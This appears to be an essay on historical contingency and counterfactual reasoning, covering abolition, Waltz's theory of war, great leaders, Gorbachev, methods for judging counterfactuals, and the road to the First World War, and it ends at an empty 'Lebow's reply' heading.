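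Industry at first helped slavery grow. British mills needed cotton, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used forced labour in industry on a huge scale. These facts count against the usual argument that industrial society was bound to end slavery anyway, because factories need mobile, educated workers and voters who work for wages will not tolerate competition from slaves. They don't show, however, that legal slavery could have lasted in a rich democracy.

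Abolition elsewhere is better evidence for the reply. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, the United States banned the import of slaves from 1808, and the enslaved people of Haiti freed themselves by revolution. But Capoccia and Kelemen warn that similar junctures are not independent if people in later ones learned from earlier ones, and the Danes acted partly because they expected Britain to follow. Brazil's slave trade ended only after British warships attacked slave ships in Brazilian ports in 1850. Abolition was also not always hard to reverse, since France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon restored it eight years later.

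British abolition lasted partly because it changed people's interests. Once British planters could no longer import slaves, they wanted the navy to stop their rivals in Cuba and Brazil from doing so. Slavery could have become entrenched in a similar way if the campaign had failed. If, to use invented figures, each later decade had a 10% chance of producing a successful campaign, the chance of no success in 200 years would be only about 12%. If the chance per decade began at 10% but fell by a fifth every decade, as slaveholders gained wealth and allies, the chance of no success would be about 60%.

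Brown's evidence concerns why the campaign began when it did, so it gives much stronger support to the claim that abolition could have come decades later than to MacAskill's suggestion that slavery could have lasted to the present. Even a delay would have been terrible. British ships carried roughly 40,000 captives a year from Africa in the decade before 1807, and at that rate another twenty years of the trade would have meant about 800,000 more.

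## Leaders or the balance of power in international politics

Sovereign states have no common government above them. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, though they do not mean disorder. For example, Parliament could end the British slave trade by passing a law, but it could end Brazil's only by sending warships. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought anarchy explained more about war than the character of any leader did.

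Waltz (1959), in *Man, the State, and War*, sorted explanations of war into three "images". In the first, wars come from the nature and behaviour of individuals. In the second, they come from how states are organised internally, for example as monarchies or democracies. In the third, they come from anarchy among states, in which nothing prevents a state from using force to get what it wants.

Waltz compared war to bank robbery. People rob banks because they want money and have a certain boldness, and many people would never do it, no matter how easy it was. But if the police became weaker, there would be more robberies even if nobody's character changed. In this sense, Waltz called anarchy a permissive cause of war, while he called the acts of particular people and states its immediate causes. Anarchy explains why wars keep happening "without explaining any given war".

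Waltz wrote in the same book that nobody can know what determines a state's policy without the first two images, despite his reputation for dismissing individuals. He also thought the images interact. For example, even a leader with no wish to expand may attack a neighbour now for fear of being too weak to resist it in ten years. In a 2001 preface, Waltz explained that he had given up the term "levels of analysis" because it made choosing a level seem like a matter of taste.

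### How competition makes states alike

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz developed the third image into a full theory. Since no authority will rescue a state under attack, each state has to provide for its own security. Waltz assumed that every state wants at least to survive, though some want much more, because a state that doesn't survive can't pursue any other aim. States that neglect their security tend to lose territory, influence or independence. Others copy what successful states do. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, for example, the other continental powers imitated its general staff. Competition and imitation therefore lead states with very different governments to behave in similar ways. In particular, they tend to balance, arming or forming alliances against a state that threatens to dominate them.

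Waltz took this reasoning from economics. A firm that finds a cheaper process by luck will take customers from its rivals whether or not its managers understand why, so the theory doesn't assume that leaders are wise. But firms often go bankrupt, whereas few states die, as Waltz acknowledged. Suppose a reckless foreign policy carries a 5% chance of disaster each year. Over fifty years, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But a leader who follows this policy for ten years has about a 60% chance of leaving office without one. Competition could therefore discipline states over several generations and still leave each leader a great deal of freedom.

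John Mearsheimer, who shares Waltz's emphasis on anarchy, makes a related criticism in *Reckless States and Realism*. He argues that if states often behave recklessly, as Waltz assumed, the world will be more competitive than Waltz's theory describes. He concludes that the theory is better at explaining how the world should work than how it does work.

Waltz (1996) wrote that his theory was meant to explain why states in similar positions behave similarly despite their internal differences, while a theory of foreign policy would explain why they behave differently. His theory could explain why the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other after 1945, but not why Kennedy answered the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a blockade instead of an air strike. An essay published by E-International Relations defends him against the charge of determinism by quoting his 1986 statement that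 structures "do not determine behaviours and outcomes".

A critic of Waltz therefore has to show that leaders change the patterns he claimed to explain, such as whether states balance against a powerful rival. Showing that a leader changed one policy is no objection to his theory.

### Byman and Pollack's case for leaders

Byman and Pollack (2001) argue in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* that Germany's victories over Austria and France should have united the other powers against it, but that Otto von Bismarck prevented this. The other powers looked to Germany for diplomatic leadership until 1890. Bismarck made defensive alliances with Austria and Russia, presented Germany as wanting no more territory in Europe, and rejected his generals' proposals to attack France or Russia first. Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890. Within a few years Germany had dropped its treaty with Russia and begun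 to build a fleet that alarmed Britain. Britain, France and Russia, which had been bitter rivals, eventually joined forces against Germany.

Byman and Pollack point out that Germany's trade, bureaucracy and social structure hardly changed around 1890, and that its power grew too gradually to explain such a sudden turn. The timing is good evidence that the change of leaders mattered, but weaker evidence that Bismarck's system could have lasted. Byman and Pollack concede that by 1900 German power had grown so much that even he might have struggled to prevent a hostile coalition. Waltz could reply that the other powers did balance against Germany, but later than expected. Like Plekhanov's claim about Robespierre, this reply is hard to test unless somebody says beforehand how long balancing should take.

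Hitler is Byman and Pollack's most obvious case. Most Germans in the 1930s wanted to overturn the Treaty of Versailles, but few were willing to fight another great war for it. When Hitler mobilised against Czechoslovakia in September 1938, crowds in Berlin turned their backs on the troops marching through the city. Britain and France were ready to accept most of Germany's demands, so Byman and Pollack think another nationalist could have recovered the lost territory without a general war. Hitler's generals opposed the attack on France in 1940, and they opposed invading the Soviet Union in 1941 while Britain was still fighting. This evidence suggests that Germany would have tried to revise the treaty under other leaders too, but that the war depended heavily on Hitler.

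Byman and Pollack also answer an argument from Waltz's *Man, the State, and War*. Waltz had said that human nature cannot explain why war broke out in 1914, because human nature was the same in 1910, when there was peace. Byman and Pollack reply that human nature is not constant, because people differ widely in traits such as aggression and greed, so differences between leaders can explain different outcomes.

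Their best illustration compares Saddam Hussein of Iraq with Hafiz al-Asad of Syria. Both were Arab dictators from minority groups who ruled through weak institutions and had stronger and weaker neighbours. When Soviet power collapsed, both feared that the United States and Israel would put more pressure on them. Saddam invaded Kuwait, while Asad curbed his support for terrorism and joined the American-led coalition against Iraq.

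Comparing two similar countries is better than looking at one leader alone, but Iraq and Syria were not in the same position. Iraq had heavy debts from its war with Iran, and Kuwait was both a creditor and a rich, weak neighbour. *The First Image Revisited* (Parasiliti, 2001) disputed Byman and Pollack's conclusion that scholars should pay more attention to leaders' personalities. Waltz's point about constants also applies to a single leader. Saddam was presumably about as reckless in 1989 as in 1990, so his recklessness can help explain why Iraq chose to invade, but something else must explain the timing.

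Byman and Pollack suggest three conditions under which leaders matter more:

- Power is concentrated in the leader's hands. Iran recovered its lost territory from Iraq in 1982, but Ayatollah Khomeini kept the war going for another six years despite growing opposition from other leading Iranians.
- The pressures on a government conflict or are ambiguous. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, British diplomats advised against provocation, defence officials doubted that the islands could be retaken, and the Treasury worried about the cost. Margaret Thatcher went to war anyway.
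- Circumstances are changing quickly. In the 1930s the aftermath of one war, the rise of fascism and communism, and the Depression had left Europe's powers divided, and Hitler played them off against one another.

These conditions fit the idea that openness varies between periods, and they can be assessed before anyone knows the result. But Byman and Pollack admit that they chose "easy" cases, in which a leader's influence was obvious, because they wanted to generate hypotheses rather than test them. So their examples show that leaders can matter a great deal, but not how often they do.

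### Why comparing leaders is difficult

A better test would put different leaders in the same situation. Robert Jervis, a political scientist known for his work on how leaders misjudge each other, discussed why this is hard in "Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?" (2013). Leaders don't reach office at random, and no two face quite the same circumstances.

Leaders can look more important than they are when circumstances affect who is chosen. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a country's elections take place in dangerous times and half in calm ones. The chance of war in the next term is 20% in dangerous times and 2% in calm ones, whoever governs. Voters choose a hawk in 80% of the dangerous elections but only 20% of the calm ones. The average chance of war is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4% under hawks, and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6% under doves. War is about three times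 as likely under hawks, even though the choice of leader has no effect on it in this example.

Selection can also hide a leader's importance. If parties reject everyone with unusual views, the people who reach office will behave alike, and a historian may wrongly conclude that personality never matters.

Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current events, uses Jervis's image of a room on fire to explain why situations also matter. Everybody runs for the door in a burning room, and any competent official will handle a routine decision in much the same way. Leaders differ most between these extremes, when there are several reasonable options. This seems to conflict with Byman and Pollack's view that leaders matter more in times of upheaval, but both can be true if some emergencies leave only one sensible course and others leave several. An invasion usually leaves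 only one, while the collapse of an alliance often leaves several.

*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, compares the backgrounds of more than 2,000 national leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004 with their records of starting wars and lesser military disputes. The data cover each leader's upbringing, education, earlier careers and military service, and the analysis uses statistics to allow for other influences, such as the type of government.

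Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts. The researchers suggest that these leaders were familiar with force as a tool of policy but had not faced its dangers. Former rebels were also especially likely to start conflicts, perhaps because they had taken great risks before and won. Serwer (2016), in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, wrote that the book should have been unnecessary because everyone already knows that leaders matter to decisions about war. That seems unfair, since hardly anyone could have guessed that service without combat would matter more than combat.

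The study is still open to Jervis's objection. Former rebels often govern just after a revolution, and Byman and Pollack themselves note that revolutionary states tend to be expansionist. A country led by a former rebel may therefore be more likely to go to war no matter who leads it. Statistical controls can reduce this problem only for differences that researchers have measured. Studies of leaders' deaths and assassinations can avoid much of it, because the timing of those changes in leadership is largely due to chance.

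### Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. In 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles, and in 1988 he announced he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops. In 1989 he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991.

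The order of events at the end of the Cold War is hard for Waltz to explain. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that the Cold War lasted as long as there were two superpowers and ended when there was only one. But most of the conflict was over by the end of 1989, when the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany and thousands of nuclear weapons. Soviet policy changed when the balance of military power had hardly changed.

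"Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War" (2000–01), by Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, gave a better structural account, stressing Soviet economic decline that had begun well before 1985. Soviet growth had slowed sharply since the 1960s, and the country was falling behind in technology. It spent a much larger share of its output on defence than the United States did, and it had to subsidise its allies. Western firms were increasingly spreading research and production across several countries, but the Soviet Union was too isolated to share the benefits. On this view, Gorbachev's new ideas about foreign policy won support largely because the old policy had become too expensive.

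Robert English, a historian of Soviet reformist thought, replied in 2002 that a government can respond to decline in several ways, including by tightening discipline, crushing dissent and keeping up the confrontation for as long as possible. He had traced Gorbachev's ideas to intellectuals who had wanted to bring their country closer to the West since the 1950s and 1960s, when the economy was still growing well. Archie Brown, Gorbachev's biographer, argued in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) that economic failure made reform necessary but did not determine what kind. He regarded Gorbachev as the only serious reformer in the Politburo, the committee that chose him as leader.

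The Politburo had ten voting members after the previous leader, Konstantin Chernenko, died. The alternatives to Gorbachev included Viktor Grishin, the 70-year-old head of the Moscow party, and Grigory Romanov, who supervised the defence industry. Neither had shown any interest in competitive elections or in letting eastern Europe choose its own governments. Gorbachev's colleagues wanted somebody younger and more energetic after three leaders had died in less than two and a half years. He had not announced plans for either reform when they chose him, and his views became more radical in office.

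Another Politburo member in Gorbachev's place would probably still have tried to save money. Even the older generation had become reluctant to use force in eastern Europe. In December 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Politburo that the Soviet Union should not send troops into Poland even if the independent trade union Solidarity took power. This supports Brooks and Wohlforth, although the Politburo never had to keep to that decision, because Poland's own government imposed martial law three days later.

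But a leader can cut costs without giving up an empire. Nikita Khrushchev reduced the Soviet armed forces by about two million in the 1950s, yet he sent tanks to crush an uprising in Hungary in 1956. Grishin or Romanov might similarly have left Afghanistan and signed arms treaties while keeping censorship, one-party rule and the threat of force in eastern Europe. Grishin might also have been another short-lived leader, in which case Gorbachev, who was only 54 in 1985, could have succeeded him and done much the same a few years later.

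Part of the disagreement is about how specifically the outcome is defined. Brooks and Wohlforth have a strong case that the Soviet Union would have adopted a cheaper foreign policy by 2000 even without Gorbachev. English and Brown have a strong case that the fall of eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 without Soviet intervention depended on him. Suppose, with invented figures, that under another leader there was a 10% chance each year from 1985 that Moscow would give up control of eastern Europe. The chance would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, within four years and about 79% within fifteen. Two historians who accepted the 10% could still disagree about how much Gorbachev mattered, because one was thinking of 1989 and the other of 2000.

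The rest of the disagreement is about fact. If the annual chance was 2% instead, the chance within fifteen years would be about 26%, and historians who held these two views would still disagree even if they chose the same description. To narrow the range, historians need evidence about what other senior officials knew of the economy and which policies they were willing to accept.

Both sides can cite Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff from 1984. He wrote in his memoirs that by the mid-1980s the economy could no longer support military confrontation with NATO, as Brooks and Wohlforth would expect a conservative officer to think. But he left his post in December 1988, just as Gorbachev announced the large troop cuts, and many observers believed that he opposed making them unilaterally. In August 1991, when Gorbachev's vice-president, defence minister and KGB chief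 tried to remove Gorbachev, Akhromeyev flew back from his holiday to help them.

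## How claims about what would have happened are tested

The claim that Gorbachev caused the peaceful end of communist rule in eastern Europe implies that this outcome would have been less likely without him. Nobody can observe the Soviet Union under Grishin, so historians need another way to judge such claims.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that anyone who explains an event is explaining why it happened instead of something else, and a single case doesn't include the alternative. Statisticians describe this as a shortage of degrees of freedom, which are the number of cases minus the number of possible causes minus one. One case and one possible cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is too few to support a causal claim. The researcher therefore has to add cases, either real or imagined.

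Support for a claim about an imagined case comes from facts about the situation and general principles about how people behave. One of Fearon's examples is Gregory Luebbert's work on Europe between the wars. Luebbert thought that Norway stayed democratic because its socialists allied with the middle peasants, and that they did so because the country had few landless labourers to recruit. He relied on the principle that parties seek allies who bring many votes, rather than comparing the number of labourers across countries. This principle implies that with more labourers, the socialists might have recruited them instead, and fascism might have followed.

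Comparing real cases also requires a counterfactual, because the researcher has to assume that no other relevant factor would have differed systematically if the suspected cause had been different.

Fearon also considers whether Cleopatra's nose caused the First World War. If her nose had been shorter, two thousand years of history might have gone differently and the war might never have happened, yet it seems odd to call the nose a cause. One of his solutions is to require that a cause make the outcome appreciably more likely. Her nose fails this test because the chance of that particular war was zero with a shorter nose and almost zero with the actual one, since countless other histories could have followed. Fearon allows that an accident such as the Greek king's monkey bite can still pass.

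### Weber's objective possibility

The German sociologist Max Weber worked out a procedure for testing claims about what would have happened in an essay from the early 1900s, which appears in English in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. He was answering the historian Eduard Meyer, who had written that Hannibal, Frederick the Great and Bismarck each started a war by their own decision, but that it was superfluous to ask whether the war would have come anyway. Weber noticed that Meyer answered such questions himself. Two shots had set off the street fighting in Berlin in March 1848, and Meyer thought it irrelevant who fired them, because without them any other accident would have started the conflict.

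In Weber's procedure, the historian picks out one condition, imagines it absent or different, and asks what people could then have expected to happen. The answer depends on the known facts of the situation and on "empirical rules" about how people usually react. An alternative is objectively possible if those facts could have produced it according to those rules. The historian therefore needs positive knowledge of what could bring the alternative about, unlike someone who says it is "possible" that a train has already left, who is only saying that they don't know.

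Weber's main example is the battle of Marathon, where the Athenians defeated a Persian army in 490 BC. Meyer thought the battle had decided between two kinds of culture. The Persians liked to rule through local religion, as they did among the Jews, so under their protection Greek oracles and mystery cults might have grown into a theocracy. The Athenian victory allowed Athens to build its fleet, stay independent and produce its drama and historical writing. Weber argued more cautiously that a religious culture was the kind of result one would expect from a Persian victory, though not a necessary one.

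Historians can check Meyer's rule against places that Persia did govern, and it fits them rather poorly. The Greek cities of Ionia, on the coast of modern Turkey, had been under Persian rule for most of the half-century before Marathon, and the philosopher Heraclitus came from one of them. Herodotus also says that a Persian general set up democracies there shortly before the battle. Meyer may still have been right about Athens, but he needed a reason to expect the Persians to treat it differently.

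Weber called a cause "adequate" if it would lead to the outcome when combined with most other circumstances one can imagine, as a loaded die favours one number however people throw it. He called any other cause a "chance" cause. If Meyer was right about Berlin, social and political conditions were the adequate cause of the revolution. If somebody could show that the revolution would probably not have happened without the two shots, they would be its chance cause. Weber added that even if the shots affected only the timing, a later outbreak might have developed differently. He thought historians could often judge which conditions favoured an outcome more, though they couldn't put numbers on it.

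### Which alternatives to allow

Weber's procedure doesn't settle which conditions a historian may change. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, distinguishes "plausible world" counterfactuals, which start from something that could easily have happened, from "miracle" counterfactuals, which need not. People can use miracle counterfactuals to discover a double standard, for instance by asking whether they would judge an invasion the same way if the two countries had swapped places. But for finding the causes of an actual event, Levy recommends changes that are easy to imagine and that follow the minimal rewrite rule, which is to alter as little of the actual past as possible.

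On 8 November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. A historian can imagine him staying another quarter of an hour while changing very little else. Imagining him with a gentle character means changing decades of his life, and the historian can't then assume that he would have been ruling Germany.

The second historian has also broken another rule, that the changed fact must be compatible with everything the argument leaves unchanged. Fearon calls this cotenability, a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Plekhanov seems to have broken the rule when he imagined Louis-Philippe as king of a France to which the Bourbons had never returned.

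The philosopher Jon Elster raised a harder case, whether a nineteenth-century America without railways would have had the internal combustion engine sooner. Answering this requires a theory of how inventions come about, but a theory good enough to do so would probably also show that railways were bound to appear when they did. Elster concluded that the better our theories are, the fewer counterfactuals we can legitimately use. Fearon replies that what matters is whether removing the railways would also remove something else that affects the answer, such as the engineering workshops that served them, and not whether the railways were bound to appear.

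Fearon expects small causes, such as a single decision, to meet this requirement more easily than large ones like nationalism. Claims about individuals are therefore easier to test than claims about structural forces, but this doesn't make them more likely to be true. A fairer way to test a structural claim is to keep the structure fixed, imagine many different small changes, and ask whether the outcome would still have happened after most of them.

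Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter rule in his introduction to *Virtual History* (1997), admitting only alternatives that surviving documents show people considered at the time. As Levy quotes him, historians need to understand how the past wasn't, "but how, to contemporaries, it might have been". The rule works well for decisions. A historian of the Politburo, for example, can look up which policies its members discussed, and has less room to invent one.

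Ferguson's rule allows only alternatives that contemporary records show people considered at the time. It works badly for accidents, because Greek ministers in 1920 presumably had no plan for the king being bitten by a monkey. It also favours people who kept minutes over people who couldn't write or had to keep their plans secret. And governments often consider schemes that could never have worked, so an alternative can satisfy the rule and still be impossible.

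### The six criteria of Tetlock and Belkin

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, combined several of these ideas into six criteria. An invented example shows how they work. One Sunday night, a large bank runs out of cash while the governor of the central bank is in hospital with appendicitis. Her deputy refuses an emergency loan. The bank closes on Monday, and three others close within a week. A historian claims that if the governor had not been ill, there would have been no banking crisis that year.

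1. **Clarity.** The claim should specify what changes and what follows. Here the governor is at her desk on Sunday night, and "no crisis" could mean that at most one bank closes before the end of December.
2. **Logical consistency.** The steps of the argument must fit together and fit the changed fact. The historian can't say that depositors trusted the governor because she would never rescue a bank, and also that she would have rescued this one.
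3. **Historical consistency.** This is the minimal rewrite. Delaying appendicitis by a week is a small change, but giving the governor legal powers that no central bank had at the time is a large one.
4. **Theoretical consistency.** The steps should agree with well-established theory. Economists generally expect an emergency loan to save a bank that is sound but short of cash, but not one whose own loans are worthless.
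5. **Statistical consistency.** The steps should agree with known frequencies. If such loans had stopped the panic in 15 of 20 similar cases abroad, the claim would be reasonable. If they had worked in only three, the historian would need to explain why this case was different.
6. **Projectability.** The reasoning should have further implications that somebody can check. If the first closure caused the panic, the other three banks should have started losing deposits on Monday. If their records show heavy withdrawals on the previous Friday, the claim is in trouble.

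The last criterion is the most valuable because it turns part of a claim about an imagined world into a claim about the real one. On the first criterion, *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) points out that it is hard to change one cause and hold everything else equal. For example, a healthy governor would also have made telephone calls and seen reports on other banks that Sunday.

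A claim can satisfy all six criteria and still be false. Another historian might argue, just as consistently, that the governor would have refused the loan too. Levy therefore wants historians to test each counterfactual against its rivals, for example by looking at how the governor had treated other banks.

### How history might return to its course

Suppose the governor does make the loan and the bank opens on Monday. If property prices are still falling, the bank may close in October anyway and cause the others to close too. A second-order counterfactual is a claim that later events would have led back to the actual outcome despite the change. Levy tells historians to pay particular attention to strategic behaviour, since people who lose from a change will often try to reverse it.

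Meyer's argument about Marathon is open to this objection. Even if the Persians had won and taken Athens, they might not have kept it. Egypt, which Persia had conquered in 525 BC, broke away near the end of the fifth century BC and stayed independent for about sixty years. The Athenians might also have regained their freedom, though it is less clear that they would then have produced the same plays.

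A historian who never considers second-order counterfactuals, in which later events return history to its course, will exaggerate the effects of accidents. But historians can just as easily assume such a return without explaining how it would happen, as Plekhanov did with Robespierre.

Long alternative histories become less likely with every step, as does Hook's chain from the October Revolution to the Second World War. If each of five steps has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all five is only about 33%. For this reason, Levy prefers short-term predictions.

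The 0.33 is the chance that this particular story would have come true, not the chance that history would have been different. If the third step fails, events may return to their actual course or go somewhere the historian never imagined. The actual past would also have looked like a long and improbable chain to someone describing it in advance.

### Hindsight and imagination

People who know how events turned out tend to think the result was more likely than it seemed beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) with an account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who weren't told the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning on average, while those told that the British had won put the chance at about 57%. Readers falsely told that the Gurkhas had won also overestimated, giving a Gurkha victory a chance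 of about 38%, compared with about 21% among readers who weren't told the result.

Levy writes that some people came to see the end of the Cold War as overdetermined, although it had once seemed highly improbable. He adds that imagining alternatives can partly correct this bias.

It can also create the opposite bias. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked specialists in international politics to estimate, for each day of the Cuban missile crisis, how likely it was to end peacefully and how likely it was to end more violently. One of these outcomes had to happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 1.

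When the experts judged all the violent endings together, the totals were only slightly above 1. Tetlock and Lebow also had experts divide the violent endings by whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The estimates for these separate types added up to totals well above 1. Picturing how the crisis could have gone wrong made it seem more dangerous to the experts, although they had learned nothing new about 1962.

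For example, an expert might put the chance of peace at 70% and the chance of violence at 30%. She then divides violence into four types and gives them 15%, 12%, 10% and 8%, which add up to 45%. Her total is now 115%, so at least one estimate is wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show which. Dividing violence into types may have reminded her of real dangers that hindsight had hidden, or it may have made her give too much weight to stories she could easily picture.

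Tetlock and Lebow found that different experts were prone to different errors. Those who valued tidy explanations tended to reject near misses that conflicted with their theories, while more open-minded experts were more likely to assign too much probability to too many scenarios. Disagreements among historians about contingency may therefore partly reflect how they think rather than the evidence.

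Every detail a writer adds to an alternative history makes the whole story less probable, but it can also make the story easier to picture and so more convincing.

### Evans's criticism of counterfactual history

The historian Richard Evans attacked the popular form of counterfactual history in *Altered Pasts* (2013). Levy quotes his complaint that "wishful thinking is everywhere in the world of historical counterfactual". Evans thought that writers often change the past to get the world they would have preferred, and he noted that many of the British ones were conservatives who regretted their country's decline. He also accused these writers of inconsistency, because they insist that chance rules history up to the event they change, but then describe the next fifty years as if only one outcome were possible.

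Levy discusses Evans's complaint together with Carr's talk of parlour games, and agrees that "counterfactuals of convenience" are a real danger. His general reply, which he takes from Fearon, is that any historian who makes a causal claim is also making a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A historian who refuses to state that second claim still depends on it, and readers have less chance to criticise it.

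Wishful thinking can affect claims of inevitability as well as alternative histories, since, as Berlin complained, inevitability can serve as an excuse. The remedy in both cases is to ask whether the author would accept the same reasoning if it led to an unwelcome result.

Evans's charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. A writer could avoid it by giving several possible results for each step, but after a few steps there would be hundreds of branches and the book would be unreadable. His criticism therefore seriously weakens long narratives about how the modern world would look if some battle had gone the other way, but it applies much less to a claim about what a cabinet would have decided the next week with one member missing.

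### Simulated histories

Computers can follow many more alternative courses of events than a writer can. Tetlock and Belkin's book included a chapter by Lars-Erik Cederman on rerunning history by computer. More recently, researchers have had language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, play the people or states involved. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), Wenyue Hua and colleagues had models act for the great powers before the two world wars. They disguised the countries' names to make the models less likely to reproduce the real events from the text they were trained on, and tried changing the event that set off the crisis.

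Such simulations help historians find possibilities they have overlooked. They also require the researcher to state the starting conditions, and they can show which changes affect the simulated outcome.

However, how often an outcome occurs in the runs depends on the model and its instructions, and may be a poor guide to what people would have done. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in invented crises. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, whereas no government has used one in war since 1945.

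Running a simulation more times doesn't correct errors in the model. If war breaks out in 700 of 1,000 runs, the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, but the model may still overstate the probability of war by 30 points.

Language models also have an extreme form of hindsight, because their training data includes what happened next. *History LLMs* (2025), a project by Daniel Göttlich and colleagues, partly remedies this by training small models only on text written before a chosen date. The earliest cut-off is 1913, so researchers can question that model about the future without the First World War affecting its answers. Its training data is still limited to published text that has survived, and doesn't include what ministers said in private.

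Researchers could at least test a model like this by having it forecast many events that happened after its cut-off date and counting how often it was right. A good record would be a reason to take its alternative histories more seriously, but an indirect one, because every event it was tested on would come from the one history that happened.

Games allow a more direct test. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a programme called FOCUS in which people answered counterfactual questions about the strategy game *Civilization V*. The organisers could change one fact, run the game again and see who was right.

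## Would the First World War have come without Sarajevo?

Few cases have given historians more evidence than the summer of 1914 about whether an accident mattered. On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, where army officers had armed the conspirators, and declared war on 28 July. Russia mobilised in support of Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium, and on 4 August Britain declared war on Germany.

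### The two attacks on the archduke

Six armed conspirators waited along the Appel Quay, the riverside road to Sarajevo's town hall. The first two did nothing. The third threw a bomb, which rolled off the folded roof of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car and exploded under the one behind, wounding two officers. The archduke carried on to the town hall, then insisted on visiting one of the wounded men in hospital.

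General Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, advised a change of route, and the cars drove back along the quay at speed. But the lead car turned into Franz Josef Street by mistake, and the archduke's driver began to follow. Potiorek ordered him to stop and back up. The car stopped near Princip, who fired twice and killed Franz Ferdinand and his wife, Sophie.

Princip had a good reason to be on the corner where the car stopped, because the published route went round it. The popular story that he had given up and gone to buy a sandwich when the car happened to stop beside him seems to have spread only in the 2000s, and accounts from the time don't mention a sandwich. The "wrong turn" followed the original plan, which nobody had properly told the drivers to abandon. If Potiorek had not changed the plan, the car would still have passed Princip, though it probably wouldn't have stopped.

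Other small changes could have saved the archduke. His chamberlain had urged him the evening before to cancel the visit, and members of his party wanted him to leave Sarajevo straight after the bomb. Six trained security officers were supposed to travel in the lead car, but their chief set off with three local policemen instead.

The plot didn't depend on Princip. Washington Free Beacon's *War and Responsibility* calls him and his accomplices easily replaceable, and notes that the same network had tried to kill the governor of Bosnia six months earlier. Another assassination was therefore fairly likely, but the victim might not have been the archduke.

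### The case that war was coming anyway

By 1914 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy belonged to one alliance and France and Russia to another, with Britain loosely attached to the second. German generals expected to fight France and Russia together. Under their Schlieffen Plan, most of the army would invade France through Belgium and try to take Paris before the Russians had advanced far into Germany. If Germany went to war with Russia over the Balkans, it would therefore begin by attacking Belgium and France.

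The plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Russia was building railways and expanding its army, and the German general staff calculated that by 1917 it could no longer defeat its two enemies one after the other. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, wanted to fight while Germany could still win. France had paid for the railways in the hope of making Germany more cautious, but the railways gave Moltke a reason to attack early.

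*Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) brings together several scholars who disagree about how much Sarajevo mattered. One of them, the political scientist William Thompson, stresses rivalries between pairs of states that regard each other as threatening competitors. By 1914 several of these rivalries had converged, so that a clash between Austria-Hungary and Serbia could set off others between Austria-Hungary and Russia, Russia and Germany, and Germany and France. Thompson treats the war as something like an industrial accident, in which faults in a complex system combine. Nobody can predict the particular combination, but a system with enough faults is likely to have an accident of some kind.

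Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five rivalries has a 4% chance of producing a serious clash in a given year. The chance of at least one clash that year is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Any such clash stays between two countries if the rivalries are separate, but can involve everyone if they are closely linked.

The German historian Fritz Fischer put more weight on what Germany's leaders wanted, so his explanation belongs largely to Waltz's second image. *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) drew attention to a programme that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, approved in September 1914. It would have made Belgium a vassal state, permanently weakened France and put much of Europe's economy under German leadership. *War of Illusions* (1969) stressed a meeting in December 1912 between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military chiefs. Moltke wanted war as soon as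 possible, while Admiral Tirpitz asked for another eighteen months, until June 1914, to prepare the navy. If Fischer was right that Germany's leaders were already planning a war, Sarajevo only gave them a pretext.

The dates are suggestive, but Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, wasn't at the 1912 meeting, and few preparations for war followed it. The September programme dates from five weeks after the fighting began, when Germany seemed to be winning, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted in June. Many historians now hold a milder view, that he didn't set out to start a European war but was willing to risk one. On this view, the war came partly because he believed it would come sooner or later and that Germany's chances were getting worse.

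The historian Paul Schroeder asked instead what could have kept the peace. He argued that the leaders of the great powers could hardly have done everything needed to avoid a war, given the rules by which those powers conducted foreign policy.

### Lebow's reply

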